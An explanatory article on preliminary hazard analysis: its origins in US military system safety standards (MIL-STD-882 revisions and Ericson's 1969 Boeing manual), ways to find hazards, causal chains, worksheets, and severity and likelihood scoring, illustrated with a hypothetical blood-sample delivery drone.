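# Preliminary hazard analysis in safety-critical engineering

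## What preliminary hazard analysis is and where it came from

Preliminary hazard analysis is the first safety analysis engineers do on a new system, usually while the design is still a concept. They list the ways the system could hurt people or break things, roughly score how bad and how likely each harm would be, and propose measures against it. Those measures go into the specification as design requirements. The result is usually a table with one row per hazard, which is the starting point for the later, more detailed risk assessment.

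The main reason to do this early is cost. An engineer can move a battery on a drawing in an afternoon, but moving it after the factory has cut its moulds requires new ones. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, estimates in *An Introduction to System Safety* that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related design decisions during concept development, requirements definition and architectural design. She gives no source for that range, so it is probably best treated as an experienced engineer's estimate.

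### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from MIL-STD-882, the US military standard for system safety. The Department of Defense published its fifth revision, MIL-STD-882E, as *System Safety* in 2012. A kettle can illustrate how the standard's definitions fit together.

A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap, which other fields call an accident, is an unplanned event, or series of events, that causes death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. For example, if an electric kettle has just boiled and its cord hangs over the edge of a kitchen counter in a house with a toddler, the hazard is scalding water that the child can pull down. The mishap is the kettle falling and scalding the child. The tug on the cord is the causal factor, the mechanism that triggers the hazard. In another system, the causal factor might be a cracked part or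 a gust of wind.

Severity is how bad the consequences of the mishap would be, in this case probably a stay in hospital. Likelihood is how often to expect the mishap over a stated exposure, say the three years in which the child can reach the cord and doesn't know better. The department calls this "probability". Risk combines severity and likelihood. A control is anything that eliminates the hazard or reduces its risk, such as a shorter cord or a warning in the instructions. The equivalent term in MIL-STD-882E is "mitigation measure".

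A preliminary hazard analysis lists dangerous conditions, but it is easy to list dangerous things instead. Revision A of the standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), gives the example that fuel in an undesired location is a hazard, while the fuel itself is not. Similarly, a kettle is meant to boil water, so listing "boiling water" as a hazard gives the designer nothing to work on. Listing "cord within a child's reach" is more useful because it suggests a requirement for a short cord.

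The abbreviation "PHA" can mean either preliminary hazard analysis or process hazard analysis, so a contract that uses only the abbreviation is ambiguous. Process hazard analysis, the usual meaning in the chemical industry, is a family of studies of plants that make or handle dangerous substances. A team doing one looks for the causes and consequences of fires, explosions and toxic releases, and can choose among several techniques, from a simple checklist to a hazard and operability study, which is a methodical search for deviations from the way the process should run. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires a process hazard analysis for any plant that handles highly hazardous chemicals above set amounts, including plants that have been running for years. Preliminary hazard analysis is a single method for any kind of system, done at the start of a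 project. The designers of a new chemical plant may well do both.

### Missiles and the end of trial and error

Military aircraft engineers used to learn about safety mostly from crashes. They designed an aircraft, pilots flew it, and when something failed, the engineers fixed it and the pilots flew again. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) calls this "fly-fix-fly" and reports that in the mid-1950s the Air Force had more than 10 aircraft mishaps for every 100,000 flight hours, at a cost of around $100 million a year. People had already objected to this approach by then. In September 1946, William Stieglitz told a meeting of the Institute of Aeronautical Sciences that "safety must be designed and built into airplanes", and that a manufacturer needed a safety group as much as it needed a stress group or a weights group.

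Ballistic missiles made the old routine intolerable. A faulty aircraft often returns with a pilot who can describe what went wrong, but a faulty missile generally destroys itself and whatever is around it. Leveson cites the Atlas F as one of the warning signs. Within eighteen months of the 71-missile fleet becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during operational testing. The Air Force had typically blamed accidents on pilot error, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management. Part of the trouble was that each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, so problems at the interfaces between subsystems went unnoticed until too late. Minuteman became the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme.

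The documented history starts with BSD Exhibit 62-41, which the Air Force's ballistic missile organisation published in April 1962 and again that October. (The Air Force Safety Agency dates it to April 1960 in one passage, but this looks like a misprint, since the agency gives 1962 elsewhere and the exhibit's number also suggests 1962.) The exhibit covered only ballistic missiles, from first design to installation and checkout. It required contractors to analyse and classify hazards systematically and to address them in a fixed order of preference, first by reducing them through design, then with safety devices, then warning devices, and finally special procedures. Engineers still use a similar order. In September 1963 the Air Force extended the approach to aircraft, space and electronic systems in specification MIL-S-38130.

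The revised specification, MIL-S-38130A, followed in June 1966 and included something like preliminary hazard analysis as a separate task. The Air Force added a "Gross Hazard Study", a comprehensive qualitative analysis meant to focus attention on safety requirements early in the concept phase. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, it was a departure from earlier, more mathematical analyses.

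Rausand and Haugen, in *History of Risk Assessment*, write that the method was introduced in 1966 to meet the Department of Defense's requirement for safety studies in all stages of system development. That date is right if a Gross Hazard Study counts as a preliminary hazard analysis. There is good reason to think it does, since Ericson (1969), in *System Safety Analytical Technology Preliminary Hazard Analysis*, a manual for Boeing, gives "Gross Hazard Analysis" as another common name for the method. The modern name seems to be slightly newer. It was in use by February 1969, when Roy Harris of the engineering firm TRW used it as the title of a talk at an Air Force and industry conference in Las Vegas.

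The rest of Rausand and Haugen's sentence fits 1969 better than 1966. According to the Air Force, MIL-S-38130A still served mainly the Air Force, and its replacement introduced the full life-cycle approach and extended coverage to every military service. The replacement was the first MIL-STD-882, the Department of Defense's eighteen-page *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for*, dated 15 July 1969. The Air Force Safety Agency also says that the explicit requirement for a preliminary hazard analysis in the concept phase began with this standard. Another of the agency's tables lists "PHA" and three other analyses as requirements of the 1962 exhibit, but it most likely uses later names for an earlier, more general requirement.

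### The Boeing manual of November 1969

Ericson's manual came out on 28 November 1969, four months after the standard, and in 26 pages it sets out how to do the work. Ericson gave the analysis three primary purposes:

- to identify hazardous elements, hazardous conditions and potential accidents
- to determine how significant their effects could be
- to establish the first design and procedural safety requirements that would eliminate or control them.

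The last of these explains the insistence on starting early. A team that first looks at safety during manufacturing can no longer set initial requirements and can only ask for expensive changes. Even then, Ericson wanted the analysis to come first, because it also shows where the rest of the safety effort should go. Managers could use it to estimate staff and cost, and analysts could use it to pick the events that warranted a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from one unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

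Three formats were in use at the time: a form with columns, a top-level fault tree, and a written narrative. Ericson thought all of them acceptable. Each recorded hazardous conditions and potential accidents with their probable causes and effects, but they differed in rigour, in the amount of information, and in how usable that information was afterwards.

Ericson preferred columns for practical reasons. A form makes the analyst go through the system methodically and answer the same questions every time, it is quick to fill in, and other people can find entries later. A fault tree is better for explaining the causes of an accident than for discovering which accidents are possible, and its top level is usually the hardest and slowest part to draw. It can also be hard to tell whether a box in the tree is a hazardous element, a hazardous condition or an accident. Ericson thought that matching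 the form's detail in a narrative would be "a lengthy and backbreaking task". Writers also tended to describe the hazards they already knew from experience in great depth and to leave serious gaps elsewhere. That objection still holds, because a long, fluent account of a few hazards can look more complete than a dull table that lists many more.

The recommended form has eleven columns. In order, they cover the subsystem or function, the mode of operation, the chain of events from hazardous element to accident, the effect, a hazard classification, the preventive measures, and "Validation". In the validation column, the analyst records whether the recommended measure has been adopted and whether it works. The form is already close to a modern programme's hazard log, which is a maintained record of every hazard, its scores, its controls and their verification.

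Ericson also complained about the name. The analysis is called "preliminary" because it is, or ought to be, the first one in a safety programme. But the team keeps updating it through contract definition and engineering development under the same title, so a reader may mistake a mature document for a first draft. Ericson advised thinking of the contents as "broad and not detailed". A manager who thinks the findings are provisional may wait for better ones before acting, and by then the design will be more expensive to change.

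Anyone reading a record from this period should first check how it numbers hazards, because the order has since been reversed. Ericson's classes run from I (safe) through II (marginal) and III (critical) to IV (catastrophic), whereas in today's military standard 1 is catastrophic. A modern reader could therefore mistake a "Class I" entry from 1969, which describes a condition that will injure nobody, for a lethal one.

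The form has no column for likelihood. Suppose a 12 kg battery-powered uncrewed aircraft carries blood samples between two hospitals over a town. If it loses power and drops onto a busy pavement, it could kill someone, which makes the hazard Class IV. If it loses power and sinks in the river with nobody near, the hazard is also Class IV, because Ericson's definition includes severe loss of performance followed by loss of the equipment. Both hazards get the same class, and nothing else on the form shows how often either event might happen or which one the designers should work on first.

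### Likelihood arrives, and the tasks go and come back

The department has revised MIL-STD-882 five times since 1969. The covers of revisions A, C and E each name the version they replaced, and together they establish all six dates. Secondary histories are unreliable here. Some call the 1969 original 882B, although that revision came fifteen years later, and the Air Force Safety Agency says revision D was created in January 2000 and published in February.

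| Version | Date on the cover | Main change for preliminary hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882 | 15 July 1969 | Analysis in the concept phase, for all services |
| 882A | 28 June 1977 | Likelihood levels; severity order reversed |
| 882B | 30 March 1984 | Separate tasks; example risk matrices in an appendix |
| 882C | 19 January 1993 | Hardware and software together; example numerical likelihoods |
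| 882D | 10 February 2000 | Task descriptions removed |
| 882E | 11 May 2012 | Task descriptions restored |

Revision A, issued by the Department of Defense in 1977, introduced six likelihood levels, from "frequent" down to "impossible", and reversed the severity categories so that Category I became catastrophic. The department advised that a procedure based on severity alone would generally be enough early in design, because the first priority was to design hazards out and likelihood generally could not be quantified at that stage. For hazards that remained after early design, likelihood could help decide which to address first. Analysts could take a rough level from the safety record of similar systems, but had to record their reasoning. Yet the paragraph on preliminary hazard analysis lists likelihood and risk among the things to evaluate, "based on the best available data". The two passages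 are in tension, and a contractor in 1977 could have defended a table with or without a likelihood column.

Some missile programmes left probability out of the preliminary hazard analysis. In August 1977, weeks after revision A, the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Organization issued its own instructions for contractors. Its *Methodology for System Safety Analysis* called for a qualitative analysis that sorted hazards by severity category only, in any format the contractor chose. Probability came in later. If a hazard in the top two categories remained at the preliminary design review, the customer decided whether it should go on to a fault tree. This was a sensible division of labour, because nobody could have supported probability figures in the early analysis.

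Copying likelihood scores from an old analysis into a new one is also risky because the definition of likelihood has changed. The Department of Defense's 1977 definition was the likelihood that a *hazard* will occur. In revision C, *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), it became the combined probability of the individual events that create the hazard. Since 2012 it has been the likelihood of the *mishap*. In the kitchen example, the cord may hang over the counter's edge most mornings, while a scald may never happen in that house. An analyst using the 1977 definition could fairly call this "frequent", but one using the current definition would choose a much lower score.

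Revision B divided the standard into tasks that a contract could call for individually. By revision C, preliminary hazard analysis was Task 202, the number it still has. The department then removed the tasks because of the acquisition reform of the mid-1990s, under which government programme managers were to specify the performance they wanted and leave the details to the contractor. Only performance-oriented military documents could stay in use. The Air Force Safety Agency reports that officials thought MIL-STD-882 important enough to keep, provided it was rewritten in that style. During the rewrite, a military programme manager generally needed a waiver to specify revision C.

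The resulting Revision D left contractors with generic steps such as "identify hazards" and "assess their risks". Users were soon unhappy with it. In *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a 2005 set of slides by an Air Force official and a Raytheon engineer, McAllister and Turner report that people considered it too "watered-down" and conclude, "We overdid it, so need a more robust standard". A first draft that restored the tasks had existed since mid-2004, and they expected publication by the end of 2005.

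The Department of Defense did not restore the task descriptions until May 2012, when it issued revision E of MIL-STD-882. In the foreword, it explains that both government and industry had asked for them. They include Task 202, preliminary hazard analysis, which doesn't apply automatically. If a contract cites MIL-STD-882E but names no task, only the definitions and general requirements bind the contractor, who must still identify hazards and assess their risks but doesn't have to provide a preliminary hazard analysis.

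## Setting the scope and finding the hazards

A team can begin a preliminary hazard analysis with very little information. For the concept phase, Ericson asked for the customer's requirements, concept drawings, block diagrams, draft procedures and trade studies, which compare competing designs. The UK Ministry of Defence's procedure *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2022) adds old hazard logs and the accident history of similar equipment. The team starts from the concept of use, a description of what people will do with the system and where, so it can look for hazards before any hardware exists.

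The analysis of the aircraft that carries blood samples across town could start with only a sketch, a block diagram, a route on a map and a page from the laboratory about how quickly it needs the samples.

British and American practice differ on what happens next. Ericson's team keeps updating its table, while the UK Ministry of Defence in principle does the analysis only once, reopens it only for major changes to the requirements or options, and leaves the detail to a separate, later procedure. The difference is mostly in how the work is recorded, because someone has to revisit the table under either approach if the hospitals move a landing pad.

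### Who should take part, and when

Few people know about every kind of hazard, so the UK Ministry of Defence recommends a group. Between them, its members need to understand:

- the system, its boundary and whatever it depends on
- how people will operate and maintain it
- the known hazards of similar systems, and whether old data still apply
- the limits of the method they are using.

The ministry warns that a group without that expertise will probably miss significant hazards. A battery engineer may not know that porters prop the storeroom door open, and a porter may not know what a dented lithium cell can do. For the blood-sample aircraft, the group should include both, along with a flight-control engineer, the remote pilot, a maintenance technician, someone from the laboratory and whoever manages helicopter landings at the hospitals.

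The ministry also wants the report to record who took part, which checklist they used and which version of the requirements they read. These details can help explain gaps in the analysis. For example, if the table has no row for battery fires, a later reviewer can check whether a battery engineer attended.

Starting late costs more and leaves the team with worse options. Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, argue that engineers who consider safety only after the main design decisions can only add redundancy or excessive design margins. Early on, the aircraft's team can reroute it over the river instead of the high street. Once the hospitals have built their pads, the designers may have to add a parachute instead, whose weight reduces the payload or the range.

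*Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) reports a survey of 100 safety practitioners. Of all the listed constraints on safety work, postponed safety decisions drew the widest agreement. Respondents most often gave the rating "significant negative impact" to inexperienced safety engineers and erroneous hazard analyses. These are opinions, and safety specialists have an interest in being consulted early.

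An early analysis can be useless if the designers never see it. According to Fleming and Leveson, trade studies usually compare factors such as mass, speed, range and cost but rarely include safety, while the preliminary hazard analysis goes on separately. The practical answer is to give the hazard table to the people choosing between designs before they decide.

### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

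People often argue for an early start by claiming that engineers make 70 to 80 percent of the decisions affecting safety in early concept work. Fleming and Leveson repeat this claim as something "estimated in the defense community", which suggests expert judgement, and a figure in their paper credits "80% of Safety Decisions" to Frola and Miller, 1984. They don't explain what Frola and Miller counted, in which projects, or how anyone decided that a decision affected safety, so it is unclear what, if anything, the 1984 work measured.

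The number also varies between accounts. Leveson's figure of 70 to 90 percent covers a longer period, which would include more decisions, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

Properly measuring the percentage of safety decisions made early would be hard but not impossible. Tan, Otto and Wood, in *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, traced missed requirements in the industrial development of uncrewed aircraft to their root causes, and sorted the work into before and after the concept and design freezes. But they were studying rework and its cost, not safety. *System safety management lessons learned from the US Army acquisition process* describes an audit closer to the subject, in which the Army Safety Center traced hazards that remained in recently fielded systems back through the acquisition process. But an audit that starts from remaining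 hazards can't count the decisions that removed hazards early, so it can't produce a percentage of all safety decisions.

A safety plan is better without the number, because the argument about the route and the parachute holds just as well if the true share is 50 percent.

### Drawing the boundary and listing the modes

Before looking for hazards, the team has to agree on what the system includes. The Department of Defense defines a system broadly enough to include facilities, personnel, data and services as well as hardware and software. A narrow boundary doesn't work because, as Leveson explains, an engineer can judge a valve's reliability by itself but can't judge whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to. Similarly, a boundary drawn around the aircraft alone would exclude the charger, so the analysis would miss the charging fire.

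Suppose the aircraft has six rotors and one 0.8-kilowatt-hour lithium-ion battery, and cruises 80 metres above a town that is 50 metres above sea level. The boundary includes the aircraft, the sample box, the spare batteries, the charger and its storeroom, the two landing pads, and the control station with its software and radio link. It also includes the remote pilot, the technicians and the hospital staff who handle the aircraft. Satellite navigation, mains electricity, the weather, the air ambulance helicopter and the people in the streets are outside, but the team still has to consider them because the system depends on them or could hurt them.

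A mode is a designated condition of the system, such as operation, storage or maintenance. The UK Ministry of Defence warns against considering only steady operation, and wants the team to cover the whole life of the system, from installation to disposal, including emergencies. For the aircraft, the modes are:

- in service: loading, take-off, cruise, landing and unloading
- on the ground: storage, charging, maintenance and transport by road
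- in an emergency: lost radio link, diversion, landing away from a pad, and recovery of a wreck with blood on board
- at the end of its life: disposal of worn-out batteries.

The batteries will probably spend more hours charging than in the air, and a group that considers only the flight will miss the hazards that arise during charging.

### From a hazard list to a hazard analysis

MIL-STD-882E splits the first pass into two tasks. In Task 201, the preliminary hazard list, the contractor examines the concept and lists its potential hazards shortly after the Department of Defense starts analysing possible solutions. The contractor must also review records of similar and older systems, including mishap reports, hazard logs, test documents and disposal plans. Unless the contract requires more, each entry needs only a brief description of the hazard and its causal factors. The contractor doesn't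 have to score the hazards or propose controls yet, so the list can be quick and rough.

Task 202, the preliminary hazard analysis, requires a wider search. The department lists twenty possible contributors to a mishap, including components, energy sources, hazardous materials, operating procedures, human error, buildings and software. For each hazard, the contractor must then add an initial risk assessment and possible controls.

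The aircraft's team can quickly dismiss two of the twenty entries, ordnance and life support, but it should record that it did. Interfaces with other systems will take longer because of the air ambulance. Off-the-shelf equipment also deserves some time, because the team will probably buy the charger from a catalogue and may know very little about what it does when a cell overheats.

### Four ways to find hazards

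Ericson named four ways to identify a hazardous element: checklists, experience, engineering judgement and intuition. The last two are difficult to teach, and a reviewer can't check whether anyone used them properly. It is easier to teach people to look at energy sources, checklists, functions that fail and past mishaps. The UK Ministry of Defence considers any single approach unlikely to be enough, and each of these four tends to miss a particular kind of hazard.

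The team can start with energy, since most physical injuries involve energy reaching a person. They list every store of energy in the system and ask how that energy could escape. Ericson listed 21 hazardous energy sources, including storage batteries, charged capacitors, rotating machinery and falling objects, and the blood-sample aircraft has all four. At 80 metres, the 12 kg aircraft has about 9 kilojoules of potential energy, while its full battery holds about 2,900 kilojoules, roughly 300 times as much. But the amount of energy is a poor guide to danger, because a falling aircraft can deliver its energy to one person in an instant, while a burning battery usually releases its energy over minutes.

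This method misses harm that does not come from a release of energy. For example, if a tube of blood gets too warm in the box or goes to the wrong laboratory, nothing burns or falls, but a patient may get the wrong treatment or get the right one too late.

Checklists cover a wider range of hazards. Ericson printed four, for general sources of hazards, energy sources, manufacturing and handling work, and space missions. Ericson considered no single list adequate and thought a team should use several, despite the repetition. The lists were also meant to prompt ideas about hazards they didn't include. The UK ministry also considers a checklist insufficient on its own, except for standard installations whose hazards have already been studied in more detail elsewhere.

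Checklists are always somewhat out of date. In May 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence added a specific checklist item on interference with the signals that equipment uses to determine location or time, such as satellite navigation, although people had been jamming those signals for many years. A team using the previous version would have found only a general entry for electromagnetic interference, and might easily have considered only an aircraft's wiring.

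The third method is to list what the system must do and ask what happens when each function goes wrong. In Task 202, the Department of Defense suggests four prompts for software commands: a command that nobody intended, one that never comes, one that comes at the wrong time, and one of the wrong size. These prompts work for almost any function. If the aircraft must hold its altitude, "never comes" means it falls, and "wrong size" means it flies at the wrong altitude. The method suits early work because engineers usually know the functions before they choose the parts.

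It is less helpful for hazards that arise when everything functions as intended. A rotor can cut a porter's fingers while spinning normally. A damaged battery can also catch fire on a shelf while performing no function.

Records of past mishaps contain details that a group would struggle to invent, such as a particular connector that shakes loose. In 1969 Ericson complained that the centres collecting this information were still maturing and that engineers couldn't always get it. Even good records may be of limited use in a new setting. A crash history from deliveries over farmland may help engineers identify the causes of engine failure, but it won't help them much in estimating how often someone will be standing underneath in a town. A really new system has no history, and Leveson points out that technology may change too fast for experience to accumulate.

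There is also some evidence that reading about failures doesn't change what people design. *Incorporating Failure Knowledge into Design Decisions for IoT Systems* (2022) reports a controlled experiment in which novices made design decisions about internet-connected devices, some of them after receiving stories of past failures. It found no difference in decisions between the groups, although the stories seemed to help people reason about how critical a decision was. Experienced engineers might react differently, but emailing accident reports to the design team is probably not enough. Someone should turn each relevant mishap into a row of the table, with a cause the designers can address.

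The UK ministry usually combines the methods in a structured what-if exercise, in which a group works through "what if" questions supported by checklists. A hazard and operability study also suits a group, but generally needs a more developed design. For the aircraft, one sensible order is energy sources, functions, old mishaps and then the checklist, because people who start with a checklist tend to stop when they reach the end of it.

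### The causal chain

The search produces a pile of fragments: "battery", "wrong height", "someone gets hit". Ericson's manual contains a simple chain for putting them in order:

hazardous element → trigger → hazardous condition → trigger → mishap

Hydrazine, a toxic rocket fuel, shows how a hazard leads to a mishap. The hazardous element is the hydrazine in the tank. A first trigger, such as a leaking valve, releases it and creates the hazardous condition, "unconfined hydrazine in the presence of personnel". The second trigger is a technician breathing in before anyone notices the leak, and the mishap is exposure to toxic vapour.

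Ericson filled in the chain out of order, though. The analyst starts with the hazardous element, then asks what it puts at risk and how the harm would come about. The answers identify the mishap, and from that the analyst works out the hazardous condition. This order is easier in practice because most people can imagine the injury before they can name the condition that precedes it.

The chain shows where designers can intervene. Ericson's other main example is an explosive device in a missile. The hazardous condition is explosives exposed to an ignition environment, and the triggers include stray signals, heat, shock and wrongly connected wires. The missile needs the explosives, and its designers can't remove the ignition environment either, so they focus mostly on the triggers. Ericson derived five hardware requirements from this example, including electrical connectors that prevent misconnection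 and a rule that no single failure may both arm and ignite the device.

In real cases, a hazardous condition can turn into a mishap simply by lasting too long, without a second event. The same event can also appear twice, first as a threat and then as the threat carried out.

In today's vocabulary, the hazardous condition is the hazard and the first trigger is a causal factor. The second trigger, which turns the hazard into a mishap, has no obvious equivalent. The Department of Defense requires the hazard log to include fields for the hazard, the causal factor, the mishap and its effects, but not for this trigger. A team that fills in only the required fields may record why the hydrazine leaked but not why someone was standing there. The team can solve this by adding a column for the second trigger.

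### Filling in the worksheet

The first column is a reference number, which should stay with the hazard permanently so that drawings and test reports can refer to it. The next columns give the subsystem or function and the operating mode. A hazard that changes much between modes needs more than one row. Loss of lift, for instance, kills people during cruise but has almost no effect during loading.

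The middle columns hold the causal chain, from the hazardous element to the mishap. The effect comes next, meaning who or what is harmed and how badly. For example, "aircraft hits pedestrian" is a mishap, and "death or serious head injury" is its effect. Separating the mishap from the effect helps later, because the severity score depends on the effect.

The remaining columns are for the initial risk, the proposed controls, the target risk, and each control's status and verification method. The team should agree on the wording of the chain before filling these in, because otherwise two people can argue about a score while imagining different accidents.

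Weak analyses are easiest to spot in the cause column. Fleming and Leveson quote a preliminary hazard analysis for a new air traffic management system that listed "Human error" as a cause, along with "Design flaw, coding error, software OS problem". Hardware, software or people cause every hazard, so a designer learns nothing from entries like these. Fleming and Leveson blame the method, arguing that analysts without design information can only identify generic causes. They were introducing a rival technique, and their criticism is only partly fair. Some causes depend on design choices nobody has made yet, but analysts can identify many others from a sketch of the system.

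Each row of the hazard table should be specific enough to help designers find controls. A vague row for a battery might give the hazard as "battery", the cause as "human error" and the mishap as "fire". That could describe almost any battery, and it leads to no control beyond telling people to be careful. A better row starts with a technician who charges the battery after a hard landing has dented one of its cells. The designers can then ask how the technician would know about the dent, whether the charger could detect it, and what else is in the room.

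Here are the first three rows for the aircraft, turned on their side to fit the page and without the risk and control columns.

| | H1: Loss of lift over people | H2: Battery fire while charging | H3: Wrong altitude command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsystem | Battery and rotors | Battery and charger | Route planning and flight control |
| Mode | Cruise | Charging | Cruise |
| Hazardous element | 12 kg aircraft, 80 m up | Energy in the battery | Aircraft moving at speed |
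| First trigger | Vibration loosens the battery connector | Technician charges a battery with a dented cell | Planner enters 80 m above ground; software reads it as 80 m above sea level |
| Hazard | Aircraft above a busy street with too little thrust to stay up | Overheating cell in a storeroom full of spare batteries | Aircraft cruising 30 m above the ground on a route with taller obstacles |
| Second trigger | A pedestrian is underneath and can't get clear | The cell ignites its neighbours while nobody is in the room | A building crane stands on the route |
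| Mishap | Aircraft hits the pedestrian | Fire spreads and smoke reaches a ward | Aircraft hits the crane and falls onto the site |
| Effect | Death or serious head injury | Burns, smoke inhalation, evacuation of patients | Death or injury of workers below; loss of the aircraft |

The short names at the top are what people would say in a meeting, and they refer to different parts of the causal chain. "Loss of lift over people" is a hazard, "battery fire" is closer to a mishap, and "wrong altitude command" is a causal factor. This mix is normal in a first list, but if the team copies the names straight into the hazard column, it will be comparing a cause in one row with an outcome in another.

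A search for broken parts would miss H3. The planner typed the intended number, the software used it, and the aircraft held the commanded height exactly, but they did not all measure height from the same zero point. Because the town is 50 metres above sea level, this mismatch removed 50 of the aircraft's 80 metres of clearance.

H1 and H3 should stay separate, although both can end with an aircraft falling on someone, because a better battery connector would help only with H1 and an agreed altitude reference would help only with H3. The lost blood sample also needs its own row, because a late result can harm a patient even if the aircraft lands undamaged at the wrong hospital.

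## Scoring severity and likelihood

The three rows for the blood-sample aircraft have no scores yet, so the designers can't tell which hazard to work on first. To score a row, the team chooses a severity category and a likelihood level for the mishap and looks up the pair in a matrix. Deciding what to score takes much longer than the lookup, which takes seconds, and two competent teams can rate the same accident two risk levels apart even if neither makes a calculation error.

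The best-known tables for scoring severity and likelihood are in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). They suit teaching because they are short and public, but an aviation authority would certify a civilian aircraft like this one under different rules. The tables also seem stable. The department issued Change 1 to the standard in September 2023, mainly to add the protection of civilians, and *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) does not list the scoring tables among the edits.

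### Severity categories

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
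| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A mishap needs to meet only one criterion in a table row to fall into that category, so the worst of the three kinds of harm decides its severity. Suppose the aircraft costs $40,000 and falls on a pedestrian. The financial loss alone might be Negligible, but a possible death makes the mishap Catastrophic.

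The injury criteria have some odd thresholds. One pedestrian who spends a month in hospital and then recovers fully counts as Marginal, while three such pedestrians count as Critical. The criteria also refer to lost work days, which don't apply to victims without jobs, such as a toddler scalded by a kettle. In revisions C and D, the department warned that most programmes would have to adapt the categories. Under revision E, a programme needs formal approval to do so. For an aircraft that flies over the public, the team could propose counting a day away from school or normal activities as a lost work day.

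The financial thresholds cover the loss from the mishap, not the cost of preventing it. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a set of conference slides named after the standard, Walker (2013) discusses whether a turbine defect is Catastrophic because it costs $11 million to fix across a fleet. Walker says the repair bill has no bearing on severity, and that the team should look at what the defect could cause, such as a crash.

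Walker adds that possible deaths on board would make the crash of a crewed aircraft Catastrophic, whereas the replacement cost would probably set the category for an uncrewed one. Using replacement cost is reasonable over an empty test range, but over a town the danger to people on the ground matters far more than the price of the aircraft.

Old scores need care here too. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D* (2000) classed a loss of more than $1 million as Catastrophic. Gill (2012) explains in *MIL-STD-882E* that the department raised the thresholds in 2012 to reflect the larger budgets of current programmes. A $3 million loss classed as Catastrophic in a 2005 analysis would now be only Critical.

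### Likelihood levels

The standard defines six likelihood levels in words, for a single item and for a fleet. Its Appendix A adds example numbers.

| Level | Single item | Fleet | Example number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to happen often in its life | Happens continuously | 0.1 or more |
| B Probable | Will happen several times in its life | Will happen frequently | 0.01 to under 0.1 |
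| C Occasional | Likely to happen at some point in its life | Will happen several times | 0.001 to under 0.01 |
| D Remote | Unlikely in its life, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 0.000001 to under 0.001 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen in its life | Unlikely, but possible | Under 0.000001 |
| F Eliminated | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | None |

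The words are mandatory, but the numbers are only an example. Appendix A defines frequency as the number of mishaps divided by an exposure, which could be the life of one item, flight hours, missile firings, miles driven or years of service. The column of numbers doesn't specify an exposure, so anyone using it has to work out which one applies. Revision D had the same cut-offs but did specify the exposure, since each number came with the phrase "in that life", meaning the life of a single item.

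If the numbers are taken per life, they also contradict the words beside them. A Probable mishap "will occur several times" in the life of an item, yet its probability in that life is below 10 percent. An Occasional mishap is supposedly likely to happen at some point, yet its probability is below 1 percent. The words and numbers would fit together quite well if the exposure were roughly one three-hundredth of the item's life, or about 17 flight hours for an aircraft that flies 5,000, but the department doesn't suggest that exposure. A team therefore has to decide whether to score by the words or by the numbers, and record its choice. The standard already requires programmes to document any numerical definitions they use.

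### The matrix and the risk assessment code

The risk matrix turns each pair of scores into one of four risk levels.

| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
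| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The severity and likelihood scores together form the risk assessment code. For example, 1C means a Catastrophic mishap with an Occasional likelihood, which the matrix rates High. The risk level affects the order of work and determines how senior the official who accepts the risk must be.

According to Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, the code replaced older labels such as the "risk assessment value", a number from 1 to 20. In revision D's example matrix, what is now 1D had the value 8 and 3A had the value 7, although a 1D mishap might kill someone on rare occasions and a 3A mishap keeps causing minor injuries. The code shows severity and likelihood separately. Only the labels changed, because every cell in revision D's example leads to the same risk level as the corresponding cell today.

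Teams should quote the code along with the risk level, since organisations can name the levels differently. A U.S. Air Force supplement for its Arnold test complex, for instance, uses Low for everything rated Medium or Low in the standard's matrix. A hazard with the code 1E, which could kill someone, would be a Medium risk in most military programmes and a Low risk at Arnold.

### A first score for loss of lift

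The row H1, loss of lift over people, ends with the aircraft hitting a pedestrian. To give it a number, the team needs a few inputs. All of these are assumptions for the sake of the example:

- the aircraft loses lift once in 10,000 flight hours
- when it does, it has a 1 percent chance of hitting a person
- a person it hits has a 50 percent chance of dying
- each aircraft flies 5,000 hours in its life.

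Multiplying the first three gives the rate of deaths:

0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0000005 per flight hour

The rate is 5 deaths per 10 million hours. Over an aircraft's 5,000-hour life, that comes to 0.0025 deaths, or one death for every 400 aircraft lives. The severity is Catastrophic because the mishap could kill someone. The likelihood is Occasional because 0.0025 per aircraft life falls between 0.001 and 0.01. Together they give a code of 1C, which is a High risk.

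The calculation assumes that the hospitals repair or replace any aircraft that falls and still fly all 5,000 hours. If they stopped flying it instead, the figure would drop to about 0.002, but the code would stay the same.

A team that used the verbal definitions instead of the numbers would probably get a different result. One death in 400 aircraft lives sounds like "unlikely, but possible", which is Remote, so the code would be 1D, a Serious risk. The numbers are better here because another engineer can check each step, but the log should record that the score is based on them.

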